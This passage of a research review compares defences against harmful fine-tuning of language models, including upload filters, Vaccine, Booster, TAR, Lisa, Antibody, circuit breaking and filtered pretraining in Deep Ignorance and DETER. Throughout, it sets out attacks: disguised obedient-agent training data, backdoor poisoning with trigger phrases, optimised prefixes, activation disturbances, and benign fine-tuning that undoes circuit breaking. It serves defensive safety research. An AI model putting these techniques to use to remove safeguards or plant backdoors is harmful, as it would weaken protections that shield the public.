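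In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The harmful ones came either from LATharm, a set of harmful questions with compliant answers, or from the obedient-agent type of data that Qi and colleagues had introduced. The attack success rate is the percentage of replies to 100 harmful questions that contain no standard refusal phrase:

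| Protection | LATharm | Obedient agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 75 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75 | 29 |
| Llama Guard | 7 | 53 |
| SafeInstruct | 93 | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 | 1 |

Performance on the summaries was almost the same in every row. Llama Guard worked well on the explicit examples and poorly on the disguised ones, though its results there varied widely between runs. SafeInstruct, a training-time defence that adds safe examples to the upload, had the opposite pattern. The two might work well together because their weaknesses differ, but Hu and colleagues tested them only separately.

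GradShield's results are impressive but weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the attack success rate is consistently below 6%. On a third harmful dataset, the rate was exactly 6%, against 16% with no protection. When 90% of the upload was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering, though a provider that follows the full procedure would presumably reject that upload. The filter's score must also be computed with a model that is still safe. When Hu and colleagues used a model that harmful data had already compromised, the filter stopped separating harmful examples from harmless ones. They also exclude attacks that a safety test can't detect, such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.

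These percentages measure the finished model, so they correspond to HF, the harm with the filter only, rather than to leakage. An experimenter can also fine-tune a model on only the ordinary part of the upload, to separate the harm done by surviving examples from that done by ordinary data. Any harm in that model comes from data that a perfect content filter would have passed.

### Number or share

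The number of harmful documents that survive filtering depends on the size of the corpus as well as the leakage rate. In the invented audit, the 690 survivors are 0.075% of the passed documents. The same filter applied to a corpus a hundred times larger would leave 69,000 survivors, but their share would be unchanged. Whether a model trained on the larger corpus is at greater risk depends on whether the number of survivors or their share matters, and the evidence on this differs by type of harm.

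The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to plant a backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents no attack succeeded. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data.

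Shilov and colleagues cite this result as a reason to worry about small amounts of harmful text that filters miss, but it supports that worry only indirectly. A backdoor's trigger never appears in ordinary text, so more ordinary text does little to counteract the backdoor. The documents that a corpus filter misses by accident have no trigger, and they do harm by teaching the model a subject.

How much knowledge a model acquires from a kind of data seems to depend heavily on that data's share of the training mixture. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them even with extensive training, and above it the model quickly memorised many more. The critical share depended on model size, so at a fixed share a small model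 could memorise very few biographies and a large enough one could memorise most of them. A leakage rate that is safe for a small model may therefore be unsafe for a large one trained on the same mixture.

Friedrich and colleagues most directly separated the effect of the number of unsafe examples from the effect of their share, though they worked with images. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of 7.94 million and a corpus of 1 million, and trained a model on each for the same number of steps. Unsafe images made up 1.2% of the larger corpus and 9.6% of the smaller one, and the models produced 20.6% and 26.2% unsafe output, respectively. A corpus of 1 million with only 12,000 unsafe images, again 1.2%, gave 21.5%, which was not significantly different from 20.6%. Because the smaller corpus repeats each image more often, they also tested the effect of repetition by doubling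 the training time at a fixed share of 0.6%. Unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

Their results also show that a model can produce unsafe images even when its training data contains no flagged ones. Such a model's output was still 16.6% unsafe, and removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged only lowered this to 13.6%. The models differed only on prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. On safe prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data, so an evaluation without harmful prompts would have missed the effect of leakage.

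For fine-tuning services, the results of Ham and colleagues suggest that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the upload when there is no defence. With a tenth of the upload harmful, the harmful score rose from 16.2 for 100 harmful examples among 1,000 to 63.2 for 250 among 2,500. The latter score was also higher than the 57.3 for 300 among 1,000, though the larger upload probably also meant more training steps. With SafeInstruct, 250 among 2,500 scored lower than 300 among 1,000, at 11.3 against 30.9. If the provider added safe examples in proportion to the size of the upload, that would explain why share mattered more with this defence.

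No comparable experiment answers this question for documents that a corpus filter misses by accident. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and used a filter to keep it from learning Spanish. Protection fell quickly when the filter missed even a little of the Spanish, but the corpus stayed the same size, so the number and share of missed Spanish stories rose together. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with a training signal that suppresses medical knowledge, does not show the effect of missed documents either, because it did not vary the classifier's quality.

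Until someone runs that experiment, developers should record the number of harmful examples that survive filtering as well as their share of the data, the size of the model, and how often training repeats each document. In an upload test, an experimenter can vary the amount of ordinary data while keeping the surviving examples and the number of training steps fixed. This shows whether a defence that works against eight harmful examples in 900 would also work against eight in 90.

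## Choosing the training-time defence

A developer who knows what kind of harmful examples a filter misses can look for a defence that should limit the damage they do, but published tests give little direct help. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, assume that a provider cannot separate the harmful examples in an upload from the rest, which fits examples that have already passed a filter. But they tested with random harmful examples from BeaverTails, and Ham and colleagues' filter caught nearly all the harmful prompts from that dataset. The other fine-tuning-service experiments in this section also used randomly chosen harmful examples, so the developer has to choose partly on how each defence works.

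Researchers usually sort defences by when they act. A provider runs a defence only once if it acts before fine-tuning, but has to run it for every customer's job if it acts during or after fine-tuning. A developer that releases weights can only use defences that act before the release.

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent side-by-side test of several defences. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples (700 for one task), a fifth of them harmful. They then had a moderation model judge its answers to 699 harmful questions. They built separate datasets for safety training, attack and evaluation because these sets overlapped in the BeaverTails data that earlier papers used.

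### Before fine-tuning

Vaccine is one of the earliest defences. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that harmful fine-tuning changed the activations a safety-trained model produced on its own safety-training examples, and that the change grew with the harmful share of the data. They therefore trained the model to keep refusing while something disturbs its activations:

min over *w* of max over ‖*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ* of *L*(*w*, *ε*)

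Here *w* is the model's weights, *L* is the loss on harmful questions paired with safe answers, *ε* is a disturbance added to the activations in every layer, and *ρ* is the maximum size of that disturbance. Each update takes two passes through the model. The first uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations to find the disturbance that would raise the loss most. The second adds that disturbance and adjusts the weights to lower the resulting loss.

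Vaccine needs neither harmful answers to train on nor control of the later fine-tuning run. It roughly doubled the time per training step on Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds. A variant, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), perturbs only selected layers to save memory.

Vaccine's original results were modest. It lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8 when 5% of the upload was harmful, but only from 60.0 to 56.6 when 20% was. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, it did worse than ordinary safety training on three of four tasks. Vaccine is now mainly of historical interest, although later methods reuse its idea of training a model to withstand disturbed activations.

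Booster simulates the attack itself. During safety training, the provider minimises

*f*(*w*) + *λ* [*h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − *α* ∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖)]

The term *f* is the loss on safe answers to harmful questions, and *h* is the loss on harmful answers to such questions. The second *h* is what that loss would be after one harmful fine-tuning step of length *α*. The bracket measures how much the model would learn from that step, and *λ* sets how heavily training penalises this learning. Each update takes three passes, one each for the gradient of *f*, the gradient of *h*, and the gradient of *h* at the weights after the step. A model trained this way starts with a lower harmful loss than an ordinary safety-trained model, but the loss falls much more slowly during harmful fine-tuning.

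Booster needs harmful answers to train on, but not many. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the harmful score fell to 5.1 with 50 harmful examples but was still 54.0 with 20. Those examples came from the same distribution as the attack, so the tests don't show how many a provider would need against an attack that used unfamiliar data.

Booster's protection also weakened as the harmful share of the upload grew. When the customer's task was to classify film reviews, its harmful score rose from 4.8 with 5% harmful data to 25.5 with 20%, while the score for ordinary safety training rose from 21.9 to 61.7. With the harmful share fixed at 10%, Booster's score also rose with the size of the upload, from 8.3 for 1,000 examples to 50.9 for 2,500. A filter should help because it reduces both the number of harmful examples and their share.

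TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates longer attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed it for released weights. They start from a model that already has some safeguard and minimise

*λ*₁ · average over attacks of *T*(attack(*w*)) + *λ*₂ · *R*(*w*)

In the main experiments, each update proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a simulated attack, and fine-tune the model with it for 64 steps.
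2. Measure *T*, a loss that is low if the attacked model is still safe.
3. Compute the gradient of *T* at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones, which avoids differentiating through the whole attack.
4. Add the gradient of *R*, which penalises errors on ordinary text and changes in the model's activations on it.

The choice of *T* was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high prediction error on harmful text, the model learned to raise the attacker's error for only the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertainty about the next token eventually impeded the attacker throughout the simulated run.

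"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using four-option questions as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge. The unprotected model answered 70.5% correctly. TAR cut that to 28.1%, and after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, average accuracy was still only 35.2%. With RMU, which disrupts the model's representation of the subject, accuracy rose from 31.2% before the attacks to 64.9% after them. However, TAR also cut accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss few developers would accept.

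TAR was less reliable against attacks unlike the simulated ones, including some with unfamiliar learning rates and some that trained only a small set of added weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and a second safeguard and finds both susceptible to simple attacks.

### During fine-tuning

A provider that controls the fine-tuning run can mix harmful questions paired with refusals into the customer's data, as SafeInstruct does. The refusals push the weights back towards safe behaviour while any harmful examples push them away, so the outcome depends on the number of each. The provider needs safe answers to the harmful questions, but no harmful answers, and has to run the extra training on every job. In the Vaccine experiments, a mixing method called VLGuard lowered the harmful score from 60.0 to 53.6 when 20% of the customer's data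 was harmful, but made no improvement at 5%.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, train on the two kinds of data in turn instead of mixing them. The model takes some steps on safety data, then some on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. Simple alternation helped less as they reduced the number of safety steps. With 500 steps of each per cycle the harmful score was 46.0, with 100 safety steps to 900 customer steps it was 48.4, and with no safety steps it was 51.6. They noticed that the weights were moving further between switches when the safety steps were few, so Lisa adds a penalty on that movement:

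- safety phase: minimise *f*(*w*) + (*ρ*/2)‖*w* − *w*₁‖²
- customer phase: minimise *u*(*w*) + (*ρ*/2)‖*w* − *w*₂‖²

Here *f* is the loss on safety data, *u* is the loss on the customer's data, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights at the end of the preceding customer phase and safety phase. The penalty keeps the weights in each phase near where the other phase finished. It doesn't tie them to the original safe weights, so they can still move far from those over many cycles.

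Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method for stopping a network from forgetting earlier tasks, ties the model to its starting point by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier training. Huang and colleagues used it as a baseline for Vaccine, and the harmful score stayed at 50.6 whether the upload contained no harmful data or 20%. This was no better than the model's starting score, because limiting changes to the weights can only preserve the safety the model already has. The model also learned the customer's task less well than with ordinary fine-tuning. With 20% harmful data, its accuracy on film reviews was 80.6%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate test on school mathematics, it was 5.8%, compared with 23.4%.

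Combining EWC with Vaccine shows the trade-off more fully. On mathematics, Vaccine alone gave a harmful score of 69.4 and an accuracy of 20.2%. Adding EWC at its strongest setting cut the harmful score to 42.8, but also cut accuracy to 6.2%. Before any fine-tuning, the Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8 and an accuracy of 2.2%, so EWC kept the harmful score low largely by stopping the model from learning. A weaker setting on film reviews gave a better trade-off, lowering the harmful score from 48.2 to 44.6 while reducing accuracy by 1.6 points.

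Antibody acts both before and during fine-tuning. In safety training it adds a penalty, much like Booster's, on how far the harmful loss could fall within a small distance of the current weights. Unlike Booster, Antibody recalculates the penalty's strength at every step, adding only as much as it needs to make the harmful loss flatter. When the loss is flat, harmful examples have small gradients and so move the weights very little. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones in their model at the start of fine-tuning.

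Small gradients can still add up over many steps, so Antibody also weights each example during fine-tuning. For a prompt *x* with the customer's answer *y* and a stock refusal *y*ᵣ, it computes

*r* = log [*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*ᵣ | *x*)]

where *P* is the probability that the current model gives to an answer. If the model would much rather refuse than give the customer's answer, *r* is low. Antibody turns the scores in each batch into weights proportional to exp(*r*/*τ*), with *τ* set to 1, and multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. An example that scores 2 below another therefore has about a seventh of the other's weight. A further term in safety training displaces the model by one harmful step and trains it to refuse from there, so that the weights stay useful if some harmful data gets through.

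The harmful scores with a fifth of the upload harmful were:

| Method | SST2 (film reviews) | AGNEWS (news topics) | GSM8K (mathematics) | AlpacaEval (instructions) | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 | 62.6 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 | 39.7 | 23.6 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Lisa | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 61.0 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
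| Antibody | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 63.5 |

Each figure is an average over three runs, except for AlpacaEval, which had one. Antibody was clearly best on the three narrow tasks, but on general instructions its harmful score was 24.2, more than twice Lisa's. Nguyen and colleagues describe Antibody as the only method that successfully defends while adapting to the various tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its score on general instructions.

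Tests on mathematics with parts of Antibody removed also showed what each part contributed. Flattening the loss lowered the harmful score from 23.9 to 13.0, weighting the examples lowered it to 4.4, and the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.2. Most of the harm left after the first stage thus disappeared when the provider changed the fine-tuning run, and someone who releases the weights cannot change that run.

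Antibody protected almost as well when 25% of the fine-tuning data was harmful as when none was. Its score, where lower is better, rose from 0.95 to 1.29, while Booster's rose from 1.38 to 13.49. Antibody's score also stayed below 10 when the number of passes over the data rose to 100, but the defence failed at high learning rates. A provider that sets the learning rate can avoid that weakness.

The defence adds considerable training time. Safety training took 5.8 hours, compared with 1.0 for ordinary safety training, and each fine-tuning job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. Fine-tuning therefore takes 77% longer for every customer, although Nguyen and colleagues call this increase minimal.

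A provider could instead use Booster for safety training and Lisa for fine-tuning. Averaged over the three narrow tasks, this combination scored 1.8 on Llama-2-7B and 1.7 on Qwen-2-7B, while Antibody scored 1.3 and 0.7 (lower is better). On Gemma-2-9B, the two older methods together did better, scoring 2.7 against Antibody's 4.7. These results are too weak to show that Antibody's integrated design is necessary.

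### After fine-tuning

A provider could repeat safety training after each fine-tuning job, but providers usually don't. Huang and colleagues write in their survey that it takes too much computation to do for every customer and may damage what the model has just learned.

Antidote makes a smaller repair by pruning (setting selected weights to zero). The provider runs known harmful examples through the fine-tuned model, estimates which weights contribute most to its handling of them, and prunes a small fraction of those weights. Because Antidote is applied after fine-tuning, it should depend less on the learning rate and number of steps than a defence applied beforehand.

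Pruning assumes that the weights behind the harmful behaviour can be separated from those the customer's task needs, and that the provider's harmful examples activate the same weights as those in the upload. If an upload taught the model to obey any instruction, for example, pruning based on violent questions might leave much of that obedience in place.

### Before releasing weights

Circuit breaking trains a model until its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original model's, which disrupts how the later layers process that text. A second loss term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The developer needs a collection of harmful text but doesn't need to control what happens after release.

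Circuit breaking barely reduces a model's usefulness, but fine-tuning can undo its protection. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran five fine-tuning attacks, after which attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only its refusal training. With TAR, the rate was 63.9%, but the model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation quality, compared with 8.0 for circuit breaking and 8.1 for the original model. This test measured refusals in a model that still had its dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking may do better when pretraining filters have already removed most of that knowledge.

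Developers can strengthen circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. Like Vaccine, this alternates between finding a small change to the model's activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour and adjusting the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. Combined with circuit breaking, it aims to keep activations on harmful text scrambled even when an attacker pushes them back towards their original values. Both methods depend on the developer's harmful text covering the right subjects. Unlike TAR, neither simulates the many weight updates of a real fine-tuning attack.

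### Which defences could act on surviving examples

The reasoning below is based on how the methods work, and it needs testing. The main consideration is whether a defence has to recognise harm and, if so, which features it uses.

Antibody's weights act as a second filter by reducing an example's influence when the model is more likely to refuse the prompt than to give the customer's answer. Two of the upload filters, Ref-Teacher and GradShield, also rely on the model's tendency to refuse. An example that doesn't trigger that tendency could pass Ref-Teacher and then receive full weight from Antibody. Qi and colleagues' obedient-agent conversations are a likely case, because a safety-trained model is unlikely to refuse them.

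A filter and Antibody would still not be entirely redundant if they used the same features, because the filter can only keep or drop an example, while Antibody can reduce the influence of one that barely passed. The overlap matters most for examples that look completely harmless on those features.

Nguyen and colleagues checked Antibody's weights on unfamiliar data, using 100 openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. The scores still separated these examples from harmless data, but Nguyen and colleagues reported no harmful score for the resulting model. A strong filter would catch examples like these, so a provider can learn little from this check about harmful examples that get past the filter.

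Booster and TAR's protection may be specific to the harm they simulated, even though neither method judges individual examples during fine-tuning. Booster limits what the model learns from a gradient step on its own set of harmful examples. If the examples that survive filtering push the weights in a different direction, there is no obvious reason for the penalty to reduce their effect. Before running a full survivor test, a developer could compare the gradients of some surviving examples with those of the examples used to train Booster, which takes little compute. Close agreement would make protection more likely but wouldn't prove it.

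Lisa, safety-data mixing and EWC treat every customer example alike, so they do not need to recognise which examples are harmful. They could therefore act on harmful examples that no filter or moderator would identify, and even on ordinary data that happens to weaken safety. However, they also hold back the customer's legitimate training, and EWC did so most severely. Lisa and mixing are also limited because they reinforce safe behaviour only on questions reasonably similar to those in the provider's safety data.

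Hu and colleagues' results fit this account, since SafeInstruct did well on the obedient-agent data that Llama Guard handled poorly. If the account is right, replacing random harmful examples with an equal number that survived filtering should weaken Antibody more than Lisa.

The choice also depends on how much harm remains after filtering. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary safety-trained model on data that was 1% harmful, about the share a good filter might leave. Its harmful score was 49.8, compared with 48.6 when none of the data was harmful, a difference of six answers in 500. If the examples that pass the filter are no more damaging than random harmful examples, a second layer may have almost nothing to remove. It would be worth adding if those examples were unusually damaging, but a defence that recognises harm the same way the filter does is poorly suited to stopping them.

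For released weights, the equivalent danger is that the developer uses the same collection of text to build the corpus filter and to train circuit breaking. Both would then miss any subject absent from that collection. Training circuit breaking on documents that the filter caught would make the overlap worse. The developer would do better to include in the training data some harmful documents found by auditing the text that passed the filter, and keep others for the survivor test.

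A provider with a good content filter could reasonably start with Lisa or safety-data mixing, and add Booster during safety training if too much harm remains. Antibody has the best scores on narrow tasks, but it takes a lot of compute and may miss the same harmful data as the filter. The last column of the table below is a prediction for a filter that screens for harmful content or signs of refusal.

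| Defence | Stage | What the provider must control or hold | Expected cost | Likely overlap with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | Safety training; harmful questions with safe answers | About twice the safety-training time | Low, but weak protection in recent tests |
| Booster | Before fine-tuning | Safety training; safe and harmful answers | Three to five times the safety-training time | Medium; depends on how closely survivors resemble its harmful examples |
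| TAR | Before fine-tuning or release | Safety training; harmful data and a range of simulated attacks | Heavy computation and a large loss of general ability | Medium; also depends on the attacker's settings |
| Safety-data mixing | During fine-tuning | The fine-tuning run; safe answers | Extra training on every job | Low |
| Lisa | During fine-tuning | The fine-tuning run; safe answers | More memory and some loss of task accuracy on every job | Low |
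| EWC | During fine-tuning | The fine-tuning run; a model that is already safe | Potentially severe loss of task accuracy | Low |
| Antibody | Before and during fine-tuning | Both training stages; safe and harmful answers | Nearly six times the safety-training time and 77% more time per job | High for the example weights, medium for the flattened loss |
| Antidote | After fine-tuning | The finished model; harmful examples | A pruning step on every job and possible loss of task accuracy | Medium to high if both use the same harmful data |
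| Circuit breaking | Before release | The weights before release; harmful and ordinary text | Little loss of conversation quality | High if both use the same harmful text |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | Before release | The same as for circuit breaking | More computation than circuit breaking alone | High if both use the same harmful text |

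## Filtered pretraining combined with post-training safeguards

The main test of combining a corpus filter with a post-training safeguard comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They pretrained several models that differed only in their training data, so they could attribute differences in knowledge to the filters. They then added circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, to filtered and unfiltered models and attacked the resulting models in several ways.

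### The models and the filters

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web pages. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final stage of pretraining on better and more specialised text. Half of that text came from web pages, and most of the rest was instructions, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

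These models are weak. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full biology benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular model of similar size, scored 72.4%. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50%, then used their remaining compute for more filtering experiments.

The filters draw on the two stages described earlier, a keyword list and a classifier that can clear documents the list has flagged. The strong filter uses only the list, and it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining documents the same way but lets the classifier clear annealing documents, so it removed only 4.96% of those. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with cleared ones to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

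They also trained models with the other two combinations. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25% on both biology tests.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| List (strong filter) | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| List (weak filter) | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
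| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

All four filters worked about equally well, so the classifier kept many harmless documents in the training data while adding almost no unwanted knowledge. The weak filter's apparent gain in general knowledge comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. On the other three general tests, the weakly filtered and unfiltered models scored within half a point of each other.

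### The biology test and its two corrections

The benchmark, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. A model can do well on it without knowing much biology, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected subsets. For the first, they showed three other models the answer options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right, leaving 868 multiple-choice questions. For the second, a cloze test, they dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The cloze test scores each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

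Filtering lowered scores on the dropped questions too, from 73.3% for the unfiltered model to 49.1% for the strongly filtered one, so the unfiltered model probably used some real knowledge on those questions as well as guessing from the options.

The filter might also have removed so many exam-like documents that the model did not learn the exam format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions that they had screened with the keyword list. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

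A more serious weakness is that the benchmark's questions and the filter's keywords come from the same collection of papers. A developer trying to remove a real danger is unlikely to have the papers used to write the test questions, so the filter may perform better on this benchmark than it would on an independent one.

### Fine-tuning against each layer alone

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on that collection of about 24,000 papers for two passes. This took 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. They ran the attack four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies they list for comparison ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

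Every model gained unwanted knowledge during fine-tuning, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the baseline at the end. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to the baseline after a little fine-tuning. In a post on EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues claim tamper resistance rather than robustness, because they expect enough good data would eventually teach a filtered model the subject.

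Circuit breaking also failed quickly under fine-tuning on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

In the conference version, O'Brien and colleagues add an attack that fine-tunes on documents the filter had removed instead of on the papers. They used the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier scored highest. With 150 million tokens of each, the models learned more from the papers, especially as measured by the cloze test. This suggests that the main attack, which used the papers, was the harder test. However, O'Brien and colleagues expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

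They also concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost, so they think good data will be harder to obtain than compute. As evidence, they note that the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates what an attacker would have to spend, because it includes writing the exam questions and covers subjects besides biology.

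### Adding circuit breaking, attack by attack

The results for the combined layers appear as charts, so the comparisons below are qualitative. The baseline is the model with neither layer.

| Attack | Filter alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved questions in the prompt | Better than the baseline | Better than the filter | More resistant |
| Optimised prefix | Better than circuit breaking on average | Worse than the filter on average | Little change |
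| Disturbed activations | Weak on multiple choice, strong on cloze | Better than the filter on multiple choice, worse on cloze | More resistant |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Below the baseline after 10,000 steps | Back to the baseline after a little fine-tuning | Slight improvement at most |
| Relevant abstract in the prompt | Close to the baseline | Not in the conference version's chart | Resistant |
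| Fine-tuning, then an abstract in the prompt | Fails | Not in the conference version's chart | Fails |

In the few-shot attack, which needs no access to the weights, the attacker puts 16 solved questions before the real one. Circuit breaking alone resisted this attack better than filtering alone, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made the model robust to it.

The optimised prefix is a string of text that an algorithm adjusts until it raises accuracy on 32 practice questions. The attacker then puts the same string before every question. Filtered models already resisted this attack well, and adding the second layer of defence made little difference.

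In the latent-space attack, the attacker has the weights and adds a disturbance, again tuned on 32 questions, to the activations at five layers. The attack raised filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions surprisingly far but did not succeed on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance brought out tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If they are right, the protection that circuit breaking added against this attack came partly from blocking those tricks, which have little to do with dangerous biology.

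Before any attack, the strongly filtered model already scores at chance on the cloze test, so adding circuit breaking can hardly lower its score. Any benefit from circuit breaking therefore has to show up on the multiple-choice test, or after an attack has raised the cloze score.

### Harmful text in the prompt

A filtered model may still be able to use information on a subject it never learned if someone pastes in a paper that explains it or connects the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, and also saw the abstract containing the answer in the open-book version.

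In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models scored near chance on closed-book questions but almost as well as the baseline on open-book ones. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever that text comes from. This is the paper's clearest case of one safeguard stopping something that the other cannot.

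The chart in the conference version shows only the baseline, filtering, and filtering with circuit breaking. It doesn't include a model with circuit breaking alone, so it can't show whether the filter contributed to the open-book result. The filter probably contributed little, since filtering alone barely lowered the open-book score.

The test always gives the model the right abstract, which is easier than having to search for it. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for the information may not gain much from a model that repeats it. The model's ability to use such text can even help a provider that keeps its weights private, because the provider could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

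No model resisted fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. Fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and the abstract provided in the test supplies the knowledge that filtering removed from the training data. If fine-tuning on ordinary text undoes circuit breaking as quickly in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one, the attacker would not need a harmful dataset for that step.

### Resisting more attacks or resisting for longer

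In the preprint, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that combining the two layers may cover a wider range of attacks. In the conference version, they make the stronger claim that circuit breaking gives filtered models greater resistance than either layer alone. The few-shot and latent-space results support this claim. For fine-tuning, however, they write in a preprint chart caption only that circuit breaking "might offer slight improvements".

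The product benchmark shows why such a pair can be useful without lasting longer. After a little fine-tuning, circuit breaking prevents almost none of the harm, so HD is close to H0 and the benchmark is close to HF, the harm with the filter alone. When the attacker supplies an abstract, filtering prevents almost none of the harm, so the benchmark is close to HD. The pair can therefore match the benchmark on both attacks by doing only as well as its better layer. This protects against both attacks, but neither becomes much harder than it was against the layer that already stopped it.

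Circuit breaking on a filtered model therefore helps most against people who use the model without changing it, such as customers of a company that hosts a copy. For someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, the data filtering is the main obstacle.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi measured how much longer a filtered model resists fine-tuning when it also has a post-training safeguard. They pretrained four small models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and treated medicine as the unwanted subject. Their filter removed 20% of the corpus's tokens, starting with the documents most related to medicine. They then applied RMU, which disrupts a model's representation of a subject. To attack each model, they fine-tuned it on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

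They also tried suppressing medicine during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that raised its prediction error on the most medical of the removed documents. The table gives the number of tokens the attacker needed, in millions:

| Parameters | Filter alone | Filter, then RMU | Filter with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
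| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU made the attack 34% to 47% longer. On the largest model, that is about 50,000 extra tokens, or roughly eight papers of the average length in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Suppression during pretraining made the attack three times as long on the smallest model and 20 times as long on the largest. Suppression also damaged related knowledge less than RMU did at the largest size. Compared with the unfiltered model, loss on biology questions (lower is better) was 0.44 higher with filtering alone, 0.59 higher with suppression and 1.13 higher with RMU.

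These results support the view that a safeguard added after pretraining does little to increase a filtered model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning, while one built into pretraining can increase it much more. But Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU only to filtered models, so their results don't show its effect without a filter. They tested suppression and filtering separately, together and against a model with neither, but only on the smallest model and with a single fine-tuning run. Suppression helped without a filter, but combining the two gave a much better trade-off between resistance and general ability.

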